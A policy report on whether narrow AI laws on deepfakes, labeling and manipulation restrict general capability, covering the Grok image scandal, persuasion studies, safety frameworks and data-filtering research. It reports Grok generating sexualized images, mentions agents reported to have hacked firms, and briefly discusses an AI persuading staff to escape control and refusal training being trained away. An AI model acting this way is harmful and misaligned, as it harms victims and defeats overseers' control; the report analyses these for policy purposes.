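The EU does not seem to have wanted less capable image models, despite the mention of training and capabilities. In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legislators wrote that the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities of AI systems" to generate images and video. They also listed acceptable safeguards. Two of these, cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, change the model itself. The others, including filters, usage restrictions and ways to report abuse, apply to the product or the company's procedures. A company that runs its generator as an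 online service can therefore leave the model unchanged if it screens users' requests and checks each finished image with a separate classifier, provided that these measures match the state of the art and work well enough.

Minnesota's stricter law, *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app or program from letting users nudify images of identifiable people with it. The law contains no defense for companies with reasonable safeguards. It exempts only tools that require the user's own technical or artistic skill, such as traditional photo-editing software. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes this as a shift from prohibiting harmful conduct to targeting the technology behind it.

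The maximum penalty under Minnesota's law is $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. If users in the state made 100,000 attempts to nudify photos and a company's filter stopped 99.9 percent of them, the remaining 100 could cost the company up to $50 million. As with Connecticut's abandoned "capable of" clause, the safest response is to withdraw the feature from the people the law protects. According to MPR News (2026), xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said in a legal complaint that it would limit its services for users in Minnesota. A federal appeals court put the law on hold in October 2026.

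### How image generators differ from language models

Most image and video generators are *diffusion models*. In training, the developer adds random noise to many captioned pictures, and the model learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's description. A model that only generates images learns how things look, but it cannot write software or operate a computer. Dangerous capabilities come mainly from language models and the agents built on them.

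A law could shut down every image generator and still leave most dangerous capabilities intact. It might even free chips and engineers for work on language models.

Some newer systems use a single network for both text and images, so a rule about pictures also applies to a model that can reason and write code. Video models may also be learning something more general than appearance. To predict what happens when a glass falls off a table, a model has to represent something about gravity and glass. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer et al., 2025) reported that Google's video model Veo 3 could detect the edges of objects and solve simple mazes without being trained for those tasks. Developers also hope to train robots and agents inside simulated worlds that such models generate.

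If video turns out to be an important route to general capability, a law that discouraged developers from building video models could slow progress along that route. But a nudity filter does little to discourage them, because a model can learn how glass breaks without producing naked pictures, and its developer can sell it to film studios and robotics companies with the filter on. The effect on general capability would matter much more if a deepfake law made all video generation illegal or unprofitable.

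### The Grok episode

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began replying to photographs of women by asking Grok, xAI's AI system, to undress the women or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualized images in eleven days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The estimate includes pictures of people in underwear or swimwear, so the number of illegal images was presumably lower.

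Governments reacted within weeks. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation, according to Holder, a lawyer at the firm KANGS. The European Commission opened one too, California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok.

xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Later in January it announced that it would block users from editing photos of real people into revealing clothing in places where this is illegal, according to Fortune (2026). The company also says that it suspends accounts that break its rules and reports suspected child abuse material. In July it began suing users whom it accused of evading Grok's filters.

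These measures restrict accounts and outputs. The location-based block is an especially clear example of the cheapest way to comply, because a company can use the same model in two countries and restrict what it does based on the user's location. The lawsuits push responsibility from the company onto its customers.

How well the measures work is disputed. Minnesota's legislature passed its ban almost unanimously. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) refers to the "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material that products like Grok's image tool generate, while xAI says the tool has "rigorous protections" against sexualized images of real people.

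xAI challenged Minnesota's ban as a violation of free speech on July 27, 2026, five days before it took effect. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the trial judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The judge did not consider whether xAI was likely to win on the constitutional question. On October 2 an appeals court suspended the law while the case continues, as reported in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The law had been in force for two months. If courts end up striking down absolute bans and keeping those that accept reasonable safeguards, companies will have even less reason to alter their models.

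There is no clear sign that the scandal slowed xAI's work on general models. On January 6, while the images were still spreading, the company announced that it had raised $20 billion and was training its next major model, Grok 5. In February, it released a test version of another general model, Grok 4.20. The funding is weak evidence, since investors had probably committed the money before the scandal. Outsiders also cannot tell how much engineering time xAI moved from training to filters. Still, several governments acted at once, putting about as much pressure on xAI as a narrow harm has ever brought on an AI developer, and the changes the company announced were to its image product.

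The episode had a larger effect on legislation. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act contained no ban on sexual deepfakes. The EU's member governments and the European Parliament both added one in March 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

### Open-weight release

xAI could respond to the scandal by changing a service that it controlled. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot do this, because the copies are on other people's computers. If a law makes developers responsible for what happens to those copies, some may decide not to publish.

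Deterring developers from releasing model weights openly is the most plausible way for a deepfake law to affect dangerous capabilities. When weights are private, strangers cannot remove the safeguards, and the developer can cut off a user who is planning an attack. The model remains just as capable in its developer's hands, so the deterrent would only limit access. To reduce the risk of catastrophe by much, it would have to apply to capable language models as well as to image generators.

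Most of the safeguards that the EU's legislators listed stop working when a developer publishes the weights:

| Safeguard | What it changes | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the training data | The model | Works until someone trains the ability back in |
| Training the model to refuse | The model | Works until someone trains the refusals away |
| Screening requests and filtering outputs | Product layer | Users can leave it out |
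| Usage limits and abuse detection | Product layer | The developer has no accounts to limit or watch |
| Acting on reports of misuse | Company procedures | The developer can fix later versions but cannot recall old copies |

The EU's ban therefore gives a company that publishes an image generator much more reason to change the model than it gives one that runs an online service. The publisher could, for example, remove sexual images from the training data. This is an exception, since the cheapest way to comply usually leaves the model unchanged. However, the change affects only a narrow ability, assuming that developers can remove it without damaging others.

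The EU also did not make publishers responsible for everything that users do later. The ban on general systems covers only material that a user can produce without significant technical modification. Developers must respond when people get around their safeguards, but the preamble requires only measures that are reasonable given how the developer released the system, and it specifically mentions open-source releases. A publisher that cleans its data and documents its tests can probably still release the model lawfully.

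Minnesota's law could be a stronger deterrent if it survives in court, because its penalty applies to each unlawful download, and a thousand downloads could cost a developer up to $500 million. But it isn't clear whether a developer still "owns or controls" a model that thousands of people have copied, or how the exemption for technical skill applies to software that users must install themselves. A cautious developer might block downloads from Minnesota, but people there could still get the model from someone else.

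#### Labels and watermarks

Labeling laws create a similar problem for open-weight models. They typically require AI-generated files to carry a *watermark*, a hidden signal that software can detect. The code released with the image model Stable Diffusion in 2022 added a watermark in a separate step that users could delete. Developers can also train a model to generate images that already contain the watermark, but further training can weaken or remove it.

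An early version of California's AB 3211, a 2024 bill, would have required AI providers to add watermarks that were as hard to remove as possible. It would also have prohibited websites from hosting any generator that did not add them. Critics feared that this would effectively ban open-weight models, since anyone could alter such a model to stop it from adding watermarks. The Assembly passed the bill 62 to 0, and OpenAI supported it, but the Senate never held a final vote.

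California instead has the AI Transparency Act, which took effect in August 2026. It requires generators with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio they create. A developer that licenses its generator to others must require them by contract to keep this function. If the developer learns that a licensee has disabled it, the developer must revoke the license within 96 hours. Revoking a license does not delete anyone's copy of a model whose weights have been published. But the developer can still comply with a contract term and, once it knows of a violation, a notice revoking the license.

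Starting in January 2027, hosting sites may not knowingly offer a generator that does not add the disclosures. This rule revives part of AB 3211 in a milder form and could make some image models harder to find. The act does not cover text, so a company can publish a language model whose output carries no disclosure.

The EU's labeling duty is broader. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to add machine-readable marks to synthetic text as well as synthetic images, audio and video, and the act's open-source exemption does not apply to this duty. Cuatrecasas notes that providers of systems already on the market before August 2, 2026 had until December 2 to comply.

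Europe's labeling rule is the one most likely to affect open-weight language models because it covers text. A developer can watermark text by making the model slightly favor certain words in a pattern that software can detect. The code that picks each word usually adds this watermark, so anyone running the weights on their own computer can turn it off. If European regulators required watermarks that users couldn't turn off, publishing a capable open-weight language model in Europe could become legally risky.

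Regulators have room to accept less robust marks, because the law requires marks to be robust only as far as is technically feasible. The duty to mark also falls on providers of AI systems, so a developer that publishes only weights can argue that it belongs to whoever builds a chatbot from them. The duty is new, and there is little evidence yet of how regulators will apply it.

#### What publishers have done

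The clearest evidence of an effect so far comes from websites that host models. Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, removed models made to depict real people in May 2025. It cited the Take It Down Act and the EU's AI Act, although payment companies had also pressed it to restrict its content. Two months later it blocked British visitors because of the UK's Online Safety Act. These changes made some adapted image models harder to obtain but did not affect capable language models.

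Developers can also release a model without its image generator. Meta did this in 2024 with Chameleon, which could produce both text and images. No deepfake law required it to, but Meta withheld image generation because of the risks and released a version that produced only text. Within a month, outside researchers had restored image generation by training a small part of the model on about 6,000 images. A court might have to decide whether this retraining counts as significant technical modification. Either way, a developer worried about deepfake laws can still publish the parts of a model that reason and write code.

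## Rules against manipulation and persuasion

A developer can release a language model without its image generator, but it cannot remove the model's ability to persuade as easily. To persuade someone, a model needs fluent language, knowledge of the subject and some idea of what the listener already thinks, all of which it also needs to teach algebra or draft a contract. Persuasion can also be a dangerous capability. An AI system trying to escape human control might talk an employee into giving it access, and a government might use a highly persuasive model to steer an electorate. A law against manipulation is therefore more likely than most narrow harm laws to limit a capability that could contribute to a catastrophe.

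The emotional-manipulation clauses in American laws on AI companions apply only to companion products and mainly protect children. The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation also protects adults and covers almost any kind of AI system.

### What Article 5 prohibits

Article 5 of the act lists the practices the EU considers unacceptable, and the first two concern manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", as quoted by the legal blog Inside Privacy. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social and economic situation.

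The European Commission adopted guidelines on these bans in February 2025. They are non-binding, as Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory points out, but they are the best available guide to how regulators will read the law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an authority applying Article 5(1)(a) has to establish all of the following:

1. Someone put the AI system on the market, put it into service or used it.
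2. The system used a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique had the aim or the effect of materially distorting behavior. It appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, and they decided something they otherwise would not have.
4. The distorted behavior caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to.
5. A plausible causal link connects the technique, the change in behavior and the harm.

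Subliminal techniques include words flashed too briefly for a viewer to notice. Manipulative techniques exploit cognitive biases or psychological weaknesses, and they are still manipulative if the person notices them but cannot resist. Deceptive techniques include unlabeled deepfakes that mislead their audience.

Under the guidelines, a company can break the ban without meaning to manipulate anyone, even though the word "purposefully" seems to require intent. The exception is when the effect was incidental and the company had taken appropriate steps to prevent it. The Commission's original proposal was narrower, covering only systems that used subliminal techniques and were intended to change behavior.

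Under Article 5(1)(b), the authority has to show that the system exploited one of the listed vulnerabilities, but doesn't have to show that it used a particular technique. Examples in the guidelines include an AI toy that keeps children playing by setting them increasingly risky challenges and a therapy chatbot that pushes people with cognitive disabilities to buy expensive medical products. A chatbot that exploits a healthy adult's grief would fall outside this ban, though Article 5(1)(a) might still cover it.

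The harm requirement narrows the prohibition considerably. Harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and regulators may consider its scale and cumulative effects, but the effects on individuals must be material and significant. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that profiling voters for political targeting could affect them significantly without causing significant harm. The guidelines also allow ordinary persuasion. A system may appeal to people's emotions if it is open about what it is doing and gives accurate information. A system that misleads people by *hallucinating*, or confidently inventing facts, is also not prohibited if the provider has warned users that this can happen.

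A chatbot that argues for lower fuel taxes might tell users that it is an AI, offer twenty facts per conversation, and move the average user's opinion several points toward its side. It would be arguing openly, and changing a user's opinion about fuel taxes hardly does that user significant harm. If several of the facts were false, a regulator could allege deception, but the company would reply that it had warned users about errors. The regulator would have a much stronger case against a chatbot that impersonates someone's grandson and asks for money.

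The cheapest way for a legitimate company to comply is to disclose that users are talking to an AI, warn them about errors, give them some control, and follow industry standards. The guidelines recommend measures of this kind. None of them requires making the model less persuasive or less capable in other ways.

### Enforcement so far

The bans began to apply on February 2, 2025, but the rules for enforcing them did not apply until August 2, 2026. Penalties can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). National authorities share enforcement with the Commission's AI Office, which gained powers over prohibited practices on August 2, 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Member states had to name their authorities by August 2025, but in March 2026 the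 Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found.

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (May 2026) is the most detailed official account of what the bans cover. Member states told the Commission that they had too few concrete cases to judge whether the bans worked. The Commission also examined 3,791 AI incidents, most from press reports between January 2024 and May 2025. It estimated that about a fifth fell under one of Article 5's prohibitions or were similar enough to need a closer look, but that share includes incidents related to bans on other subjects, such as facial recognition.

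According to the Commission, the two bans may cover the most harmful companion and self-help chatbots and some political disinformation. They may also cover AI systems made for scams, if the financial loss is significant and an authority can link it to the system. They do not cover sexual deepfakes, because these do not manipulate the victim into doing anything harmful. The EU's separate nudification ban fills this gap.

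One member state wanted the Commission to consider banning AI systems intended to develop or spread malware. Such a ban would have put a dangerous capability on the same list as manipulation. The Commission thought other EU laws covered the risk well enough and only marked the idea for further monitoring.

No authority appears to have announced a penalty under either manipulation ban by early December 2026. The AI Office's best-known case concerns hacking. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms. Four months is too short to conclude that the manipulation bans will go unenforced, but no company can yet have learned from them what a regulator would make it change.

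Other European rules on manipulation may have more practical effect. According to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026), in August 2026 the EU made ChatGPT the first AI chatbot on its list of digital services that face stricter scrutiny. Large services on this list must assess the risks their design creates for society and adapt their algorithms to reduce those risks.

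The Commission also proposed a Digital Fairness Act on November 11. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the proposal would forbid businesses to run online interfaces that are likely to manipulate consumers or materially distort their economic behavior. This general test does not mention significant harm, so it would be easier to meet than Article 5's. The Commission could fine businesses up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover. But the proposal regulates interfaces and sales practices, so a company would comply by redesigning its screens and prompts, which are part of the product layer.

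### How safety frameworks treat the same ability

Article 5 forbids certain uses of persuasion, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models covers a model's ability to persuade. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most advanced models. Its safety and security chapter, which the European Commission (2025) published in July, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. The others are loss of control, cyberattack, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

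The code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the behavior or beliefs of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting. The definition does not require significant harm to each individual, so it can cover a political campaign that Article 5 would probably miss. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025), an advocacy group, welcomed the category but found the wording too vague about elections and civic participation.

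Signatories' evaluators must also try to bring out a model's full ability, beyond what it does by default, including through additional training and careful prompting. They must be at least as skilled at this as the people likely to misuse the model, and they should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the company has to reduce it. The code therefore comes closer than Article 5 to restricting the ability itself. But it serves as a frontier law and was written for catastrophic risks, so its treatment of persuasion is not a side effect of the narrow ban.

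Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. Under the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably lead to severe, large-scale harm. The company still labels this level exploratory. It recommends the same protection against model theft as for its critical levels on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It argues against costlier security because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society can build defenses.

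Google DeepMind could release a model that reached the level without making it less persuasive if, after adding safeguards such as refusal training, monitoring and user verification, the company judged the remaining risk acceptable. For risks of misuse, the company's own staff could use and develop the model without that judgment.

OpenAI, by contrast, has dropped persuasion from the risks its framework tracks. An early beta version tracked persuasion along with cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April 15, has only three tracked categories. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (a document describing how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

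All three of these measures address propensity or use. That is defensible if the danger lies mainly in how people deploy a persuasive model. But without a tracked category, the framework does not set a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI has to stop and add protection. Fortune (2025) quoted critics of the change. It also quoted the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, who was happy with the update overall but objected that the new framework no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. That omission matters a lot for persuasion, given what experiments have found about what makes models persuasive. However, OpenAI has signed the EU code, so it still has to assess harmful manipulation for the advanced models it offers in Europe.

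California's SB 53 takes a third approach. Its definition of catastrophic risk does not mention persuasion at all.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest study of the question. The researchers, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models. They instructed the model to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

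When simply told to be as persuasive as possible, the models moved opinions by an average of 8.3 points, a large effect for political messaging. GPT-4.5 was 52 percent more persuasive in a dialogue than in a 200-word message. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants retained 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect.

The researchers then measured what made some conversations more persuasive than others.

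| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in pretraining, across all models | 1.59 |
| The same, among models with identical post-training | 1.83 |
| A March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of an August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Choosing each reply with a reward model, on open-weight models | 2.32 |
| Choosing each reply with a reward model, on companies' finished models | 0.63 |
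| Further training on successful persuasive conversations | 0.26 (could be chance) |
| An instruction to provide facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Personalizing the argument to the user | 0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size and to differ only in their post-training. Their difference in persuasiveness is about what the study's trend line would predict from a 160-fold increase in computing power. OpenAI presumably was not trying to make the newer version better at political argument, so ordinary post-training may change a model's persuasiveness by accident.

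A *reward model* is a separate program that scores possible replies. The researchers trained one on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift the user's opinion. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one that the reward model scored highest. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The study classes this method as post-training, but choosing among drafts does not alter the chatbot's parameters, so a company could add or remove the reward model without retraining the chatbot.

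Of the eight strategies the researchers tried, telling models to supply information worked best. It worked better than psychological techniques such as storytelling, and appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the basic instruction. Under the information strategy, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under the other strategies. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but this correlation does not prove that the claims themselves changed people's minds.

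The team checked 466,769 claims, using an AI model and professional fact-checkers, and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate.

Lawmakers should use some caution in basing a law on these results. The participants were paid, and although most kept talking well past the required minimum, a voter at home may close the window after one message. The study may also understate what current models can do, because its newest models date from the first half of 2025. Earlier systems had failed to match professional debaters, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI now surpasses even specialists. One of its experiments compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions.

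Google DeepMind (2026) studied manipulation more directly by measuring participants' attitudes, randomly assigning them to no AI, a model with explicit steering, or a model without it, and then measuring their attitudes again along with their behavior. It recorded efficacy (whether manipulation worked) separately from propensity (how often the model attempted it). A law can greatly reduce propensity without changing efficacy.

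### Complying without a weaker model

If persuasiveness comes largely from post-training and prompting, a company can satisfy a strict rule by changing those steps. Suppose the EU prohibited any chatbot that moved political opinions by more than five points in a standard test. A company whose chatbot scored nine could instruct it to present both sides, train it to stop arguing once the user disagrees, and repeat the test. The company would not have to pretrain a smaller model, and it could keep improving its models at programming, planning and science.

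The experiments suggest that persuasion depends partly on general capability, since larger models were more persuasive when the researchers held post-training constant. A model that argues with 25 facts needs to know them and see how they bear on the question, and it learns much of that in pretraining. If models keep improving, a company may have to suppress more and more persuasive ability to stay under the same limit. At some point this could make the model noticeably worse at explaining things or giving advice, which would give the company a reason to resist the rule or, less probably, to restrain the model's development. The data from 2025 do not suggest that companies were near that point, since a change in post-training could outweigh the effect of a very large increase in scale.

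A limit on commercial chatbots would also do little to stop people who want to manipulate others, because they could download an open-weight model and add their own reward model. Training a reward model takes tens of thousands of conversations, which is expensive for a lone fraudster but not for a government or a well-funded political group. Article 5 applies to organizations that use AI systems as well as those that sell them, so it would be illegal for such a group to manipulate Europeans in the ways the article describes, but the group would still be able to do it.

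A rule about accuracy might not avoid these problems, even though the most persuasive models in the experiments made more false claims. A company could comply by making its model less argumentative, but it could also connect the model to better sources and train it to check its facts, which would make it more capable. It is an open question whether true claims alone would persuade as well as the mixture of true and false claims in the study. If they did, an accuracy rule would make the model more accurate without reducing its influence.

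Rules against manipulation might still help people control AI in two ways, though neither would reduce general capability. A ban on manipulative effects, rather than intentions, gives companies a reason to measure how persuasive a model is before each release, and those measurements would be useful to anyone assessing more serious risks. Training a model not to deceive customers might also make it less likely to deceive the people who oversee it, if the training carries over to other situations.

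### When manipulation is itself the route to catastrophe

A number of researchers think that mass persuasion and dependence on AI are part of how a catastrophe could happen, so a law against them reduces the risk whether or not models keep getting more capable. This differs from the assumption used so far in this report, that a narrow law matters for catastrophe only if it restrains some further ability, such as skill at cyberattack.

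*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is a single overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative catastrophe builds up from smaller harms that are usually treated as matters of ethics or social policy. In one scenario, manipulation, surveillance, insecurity, economic disruption and the loss of rights together weaken institutions for years, until a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes a collapse. If this is right, "present harms" and "catastrophic risks" are only partly distinct, since the first can turn into the second.

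*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a slower loss of human influence that does not need a hostile AI or a sudden leap in ability. Each step could look sensible to the people taking it. Economies and governments have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and voters. As AI takes over more of this work, that need weakens, and so does the pressure to serve human interests. If AI systems write most of what people read and provide much of their company, they will also shape culture and what people want, including whether they want to take back control.

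The accumulative view is a serious reply to the cheapest-compliance test. The test shows that a company can obey a manipulation law and keep its capable model. On the accumulative view, this is no objection to the law, because the danger comes from what widely used products do to their users. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, and nearly all of them use products from companies that can be fined. Changing how those products behave would therefore affect most of the exposure, even if every determined propagandist ignored the law. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion, that much of the work of managing gradual loss of control has to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI.

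But the same work also describes a path to disaster in which AI displaces people from their jobs until they cannot afford basic necessities. A ban on manipulation would not prevent that. Kulveit and colleagues think prevention would require international coordination, comprehensive regulation and major social interventions. By their account, a law against manipulation could remove only one of several causes, and the others might be enough to bring about disaster.

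Article 5 also fits the accumulative view badly. If a popular assistant slightly lowered each of ten million users' trust in the courts, the harm could accumulate, but under the guidelines no individual effect would be significant enough to prohibit. The ban would still cover a fraud that ruined one pensioner. A law designed for accumulative risk would look more like the code of practice, which considers effects on whole populations.

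Critics also doubt that the gradual scenarios are specified well enough to guide policy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues lack mechanisms. Both accounts assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people steadily lose power. But a society in serious trouble might be unable to keep funding and building better AI, and people who notice that they are losing influence might organize to stop that loss.

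Supporters of the accumulative view would need to show that small effects on beliefs last and add up to make their case for manipulation laws. The month-long follow-up to a single conversation is a start, but nobody has measured what happens to people who talk to the same assistant daily for five years, or who hear from several assistants that disagree. Supporters would also need to identify a point past which the damage is hard to reverse. Finally, they would need to show that a law would lower people's total exposure instead of moving them to another product.

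Those who dismiss manipulation laws as irrelevant to catastrophe also have to defend their view. They would have to show that the most likely catastrophes depend on abilities such as weapons design and cyberattack, and that persuasion is not an important step in them. Evidence that companies can comply cheaply is not enough. The second point is difficult to show because many scenarios of sudden takeover include a stage at which an AI system, or a person using one, has to win the cooperation of people who could stop it.

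## Removing one ability without losing the rest

Persuasion is hard to legislate against because a model persuades with the same abilities it uses to explain. If every behavior that legislators dislike were like that, narrow harm laws would limit general capability, even unintentionally. But if a developer can remove the forbidden behavior without affecting the model's other abilities, complying with the law leaves general capability intact. Since 2025, researchers have tested this by trying to remove particular kinds of knowledge from models and measuring what else the models lost.

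A company that cannot remove a harmful behavior from a model without losing other abilities may still be able to block it in the product layer. A law against that behavior therefore constrains general capability through the model only when both removal and blocking fail.

### From output filters to training data

Filters block some inputs and outputs without changing the model, so it retains the knowledge it had before. One classifier scores each message before it reaches the model, another scores the reply, and the company blocks anything above a set score. Anthropic built a filter for nuclear topics with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the American agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile. The agency had to protect classified information and the company had to protect its users' data, so neither could share real examples. Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts,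 some concerning and some benign, and the agency checked whether the classifier had labeled them correctly.

Refusal training changes how a model responds. The developer trains the model on forbidden requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with ordinary answers, until it refuses only the forbidden ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, relays the argument that such training often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities that are still there. Sometimes further training on harmless data is enough to weaken the refusals. *DataShield* (2026) reports tests in which training on the same everyday instructions caused no obvious loss of safety in one open-weight model, Llama 3, but a severe loss in another, Qwen2.5.

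Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself. The developer starts with a finished model and two collections of text, one to forget and one to retain. A well-known method called RMU trains the model so that text from the "forget" collection produces a random pattern of internal activity, while text from the "retain" collection produces much the same activity as before.

In data filtering, the developer scores the training documents, removes those above some threshold, and pretrains the model on the rest. This is cheap if the developer was about to train a new model anyway, but extremely expensive if it has to repeat a finished training run to satisfy a single law.

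A company that runs its own service can usually satisfy companion and deepfake laws with filters and refusals. Users can remove those safeguards from a model whose weights are published, so unlearning and filtering the training data matter more to developers that publish weights. These two methods also provide the best evidence on whether a model can lose one ability and keep the rest.

### What else the model loses

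O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep language models from learning biology that might help someone build a weapon. As a fairly harmless stand-in, they used the facts about viruses and laboratory techniques covered by a public test called WMDP-Bio. They used a language model to extract key terms from about 24,000 documents on these subjects, then removed every training document that contained at least two of the terms, which came to about 8 percent of the pretraining data. In a less strict version, they used a small classifier to check the flagged documents from the final phase of training and restored the ones it classified as harmless.

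The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered data. When these models had to assess each possible answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance on the biology questions. On 53 subjects outside biology, and on tests of common sense and reading comprehension, they scored about as well as a model trained on the unfiltered data. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

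Anthropic's experiment had a more modest result. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and pretrained new models on the remainder. On multiple-choice questions about such weapons, where guessing scores 25 percent, accuracy fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Without filtering, the model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, so it had little of this knowledge to lose. Filtering cut that margin to 5.8 points, which Anthropic describes as a 33 percent reduction. Scores on general knowledge, code, prose, chemistry and biology did not drop significantly at the threshold the team chose, though an overly aggressive filter mainly hurt chemistry and biology.

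The same experiment shows how easily a developer can misjudge a filter. One classifier was the best at recognizing harmful documents the team had generated for testing. When the researchers added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than a model trained on unfiltered data.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, wanted their models to lose medicine and keep biology. They got a much larger effect by filtering *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a model reads, than by filtering whole documents. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the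 fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model's biology scores fell slightly, and its scores in other sciences and the humanities did not fall noticeably.

That study used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, but a narrow harm law could plausibly target medicine itself. If a state forbade general-purpose chatbots to give medical advice, a developer could remove medicine from its training data. If these results hold for larger models, the model would lose only a little biology as well. But the developer would also lose hospitals and drug companies as customers, so it would almost certainly leave the model unchanged and filter its answers in that state. Under either option, the law would not constrain general capability.

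Filtering also seems to be selective in protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids as a chatbot's model learns from text. Biologists use them to predict, for example, what a mutation will do. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models with and without viral proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved 99 percent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins, but only 36 percent as much for viral proteins. But retroviruses accounted for most of the lost ability, and filtering made almost no difference for some other virus families.

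Filtering may weaken a model even when its benchmark scores hold up. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that one filter caught 98 percent of the material it targeted, but only 44 percent of what it removed was harmful, and it discarded over 8 percent of the training data. O'Brien's team concedes that losing so much text could change a model in ways that standard tests miss. In Rathi and Radford's study, the model trained with whole documents removed later had trouble learning to refuse only medical questions, and refused ordinary ones almost as often. A law that forced developers to filter for dozens of separate harms might noticeably reduce general capability. No one has tested that, and better filters would lessen the effect.

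Hacking is the most important case where it is doubtful that one ability can be removed without losing others. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities that are closely intertwined with useful ones, as offensive hacking is with defensive security. If a law banned distributing models that can write malicious software, developers might have to give up much of their models' programming ability to comply. They would probably lobby for a rule that instead let them verify security professionals and monitor for abuse, and legislators who wanted secure software would have good reason to agree.

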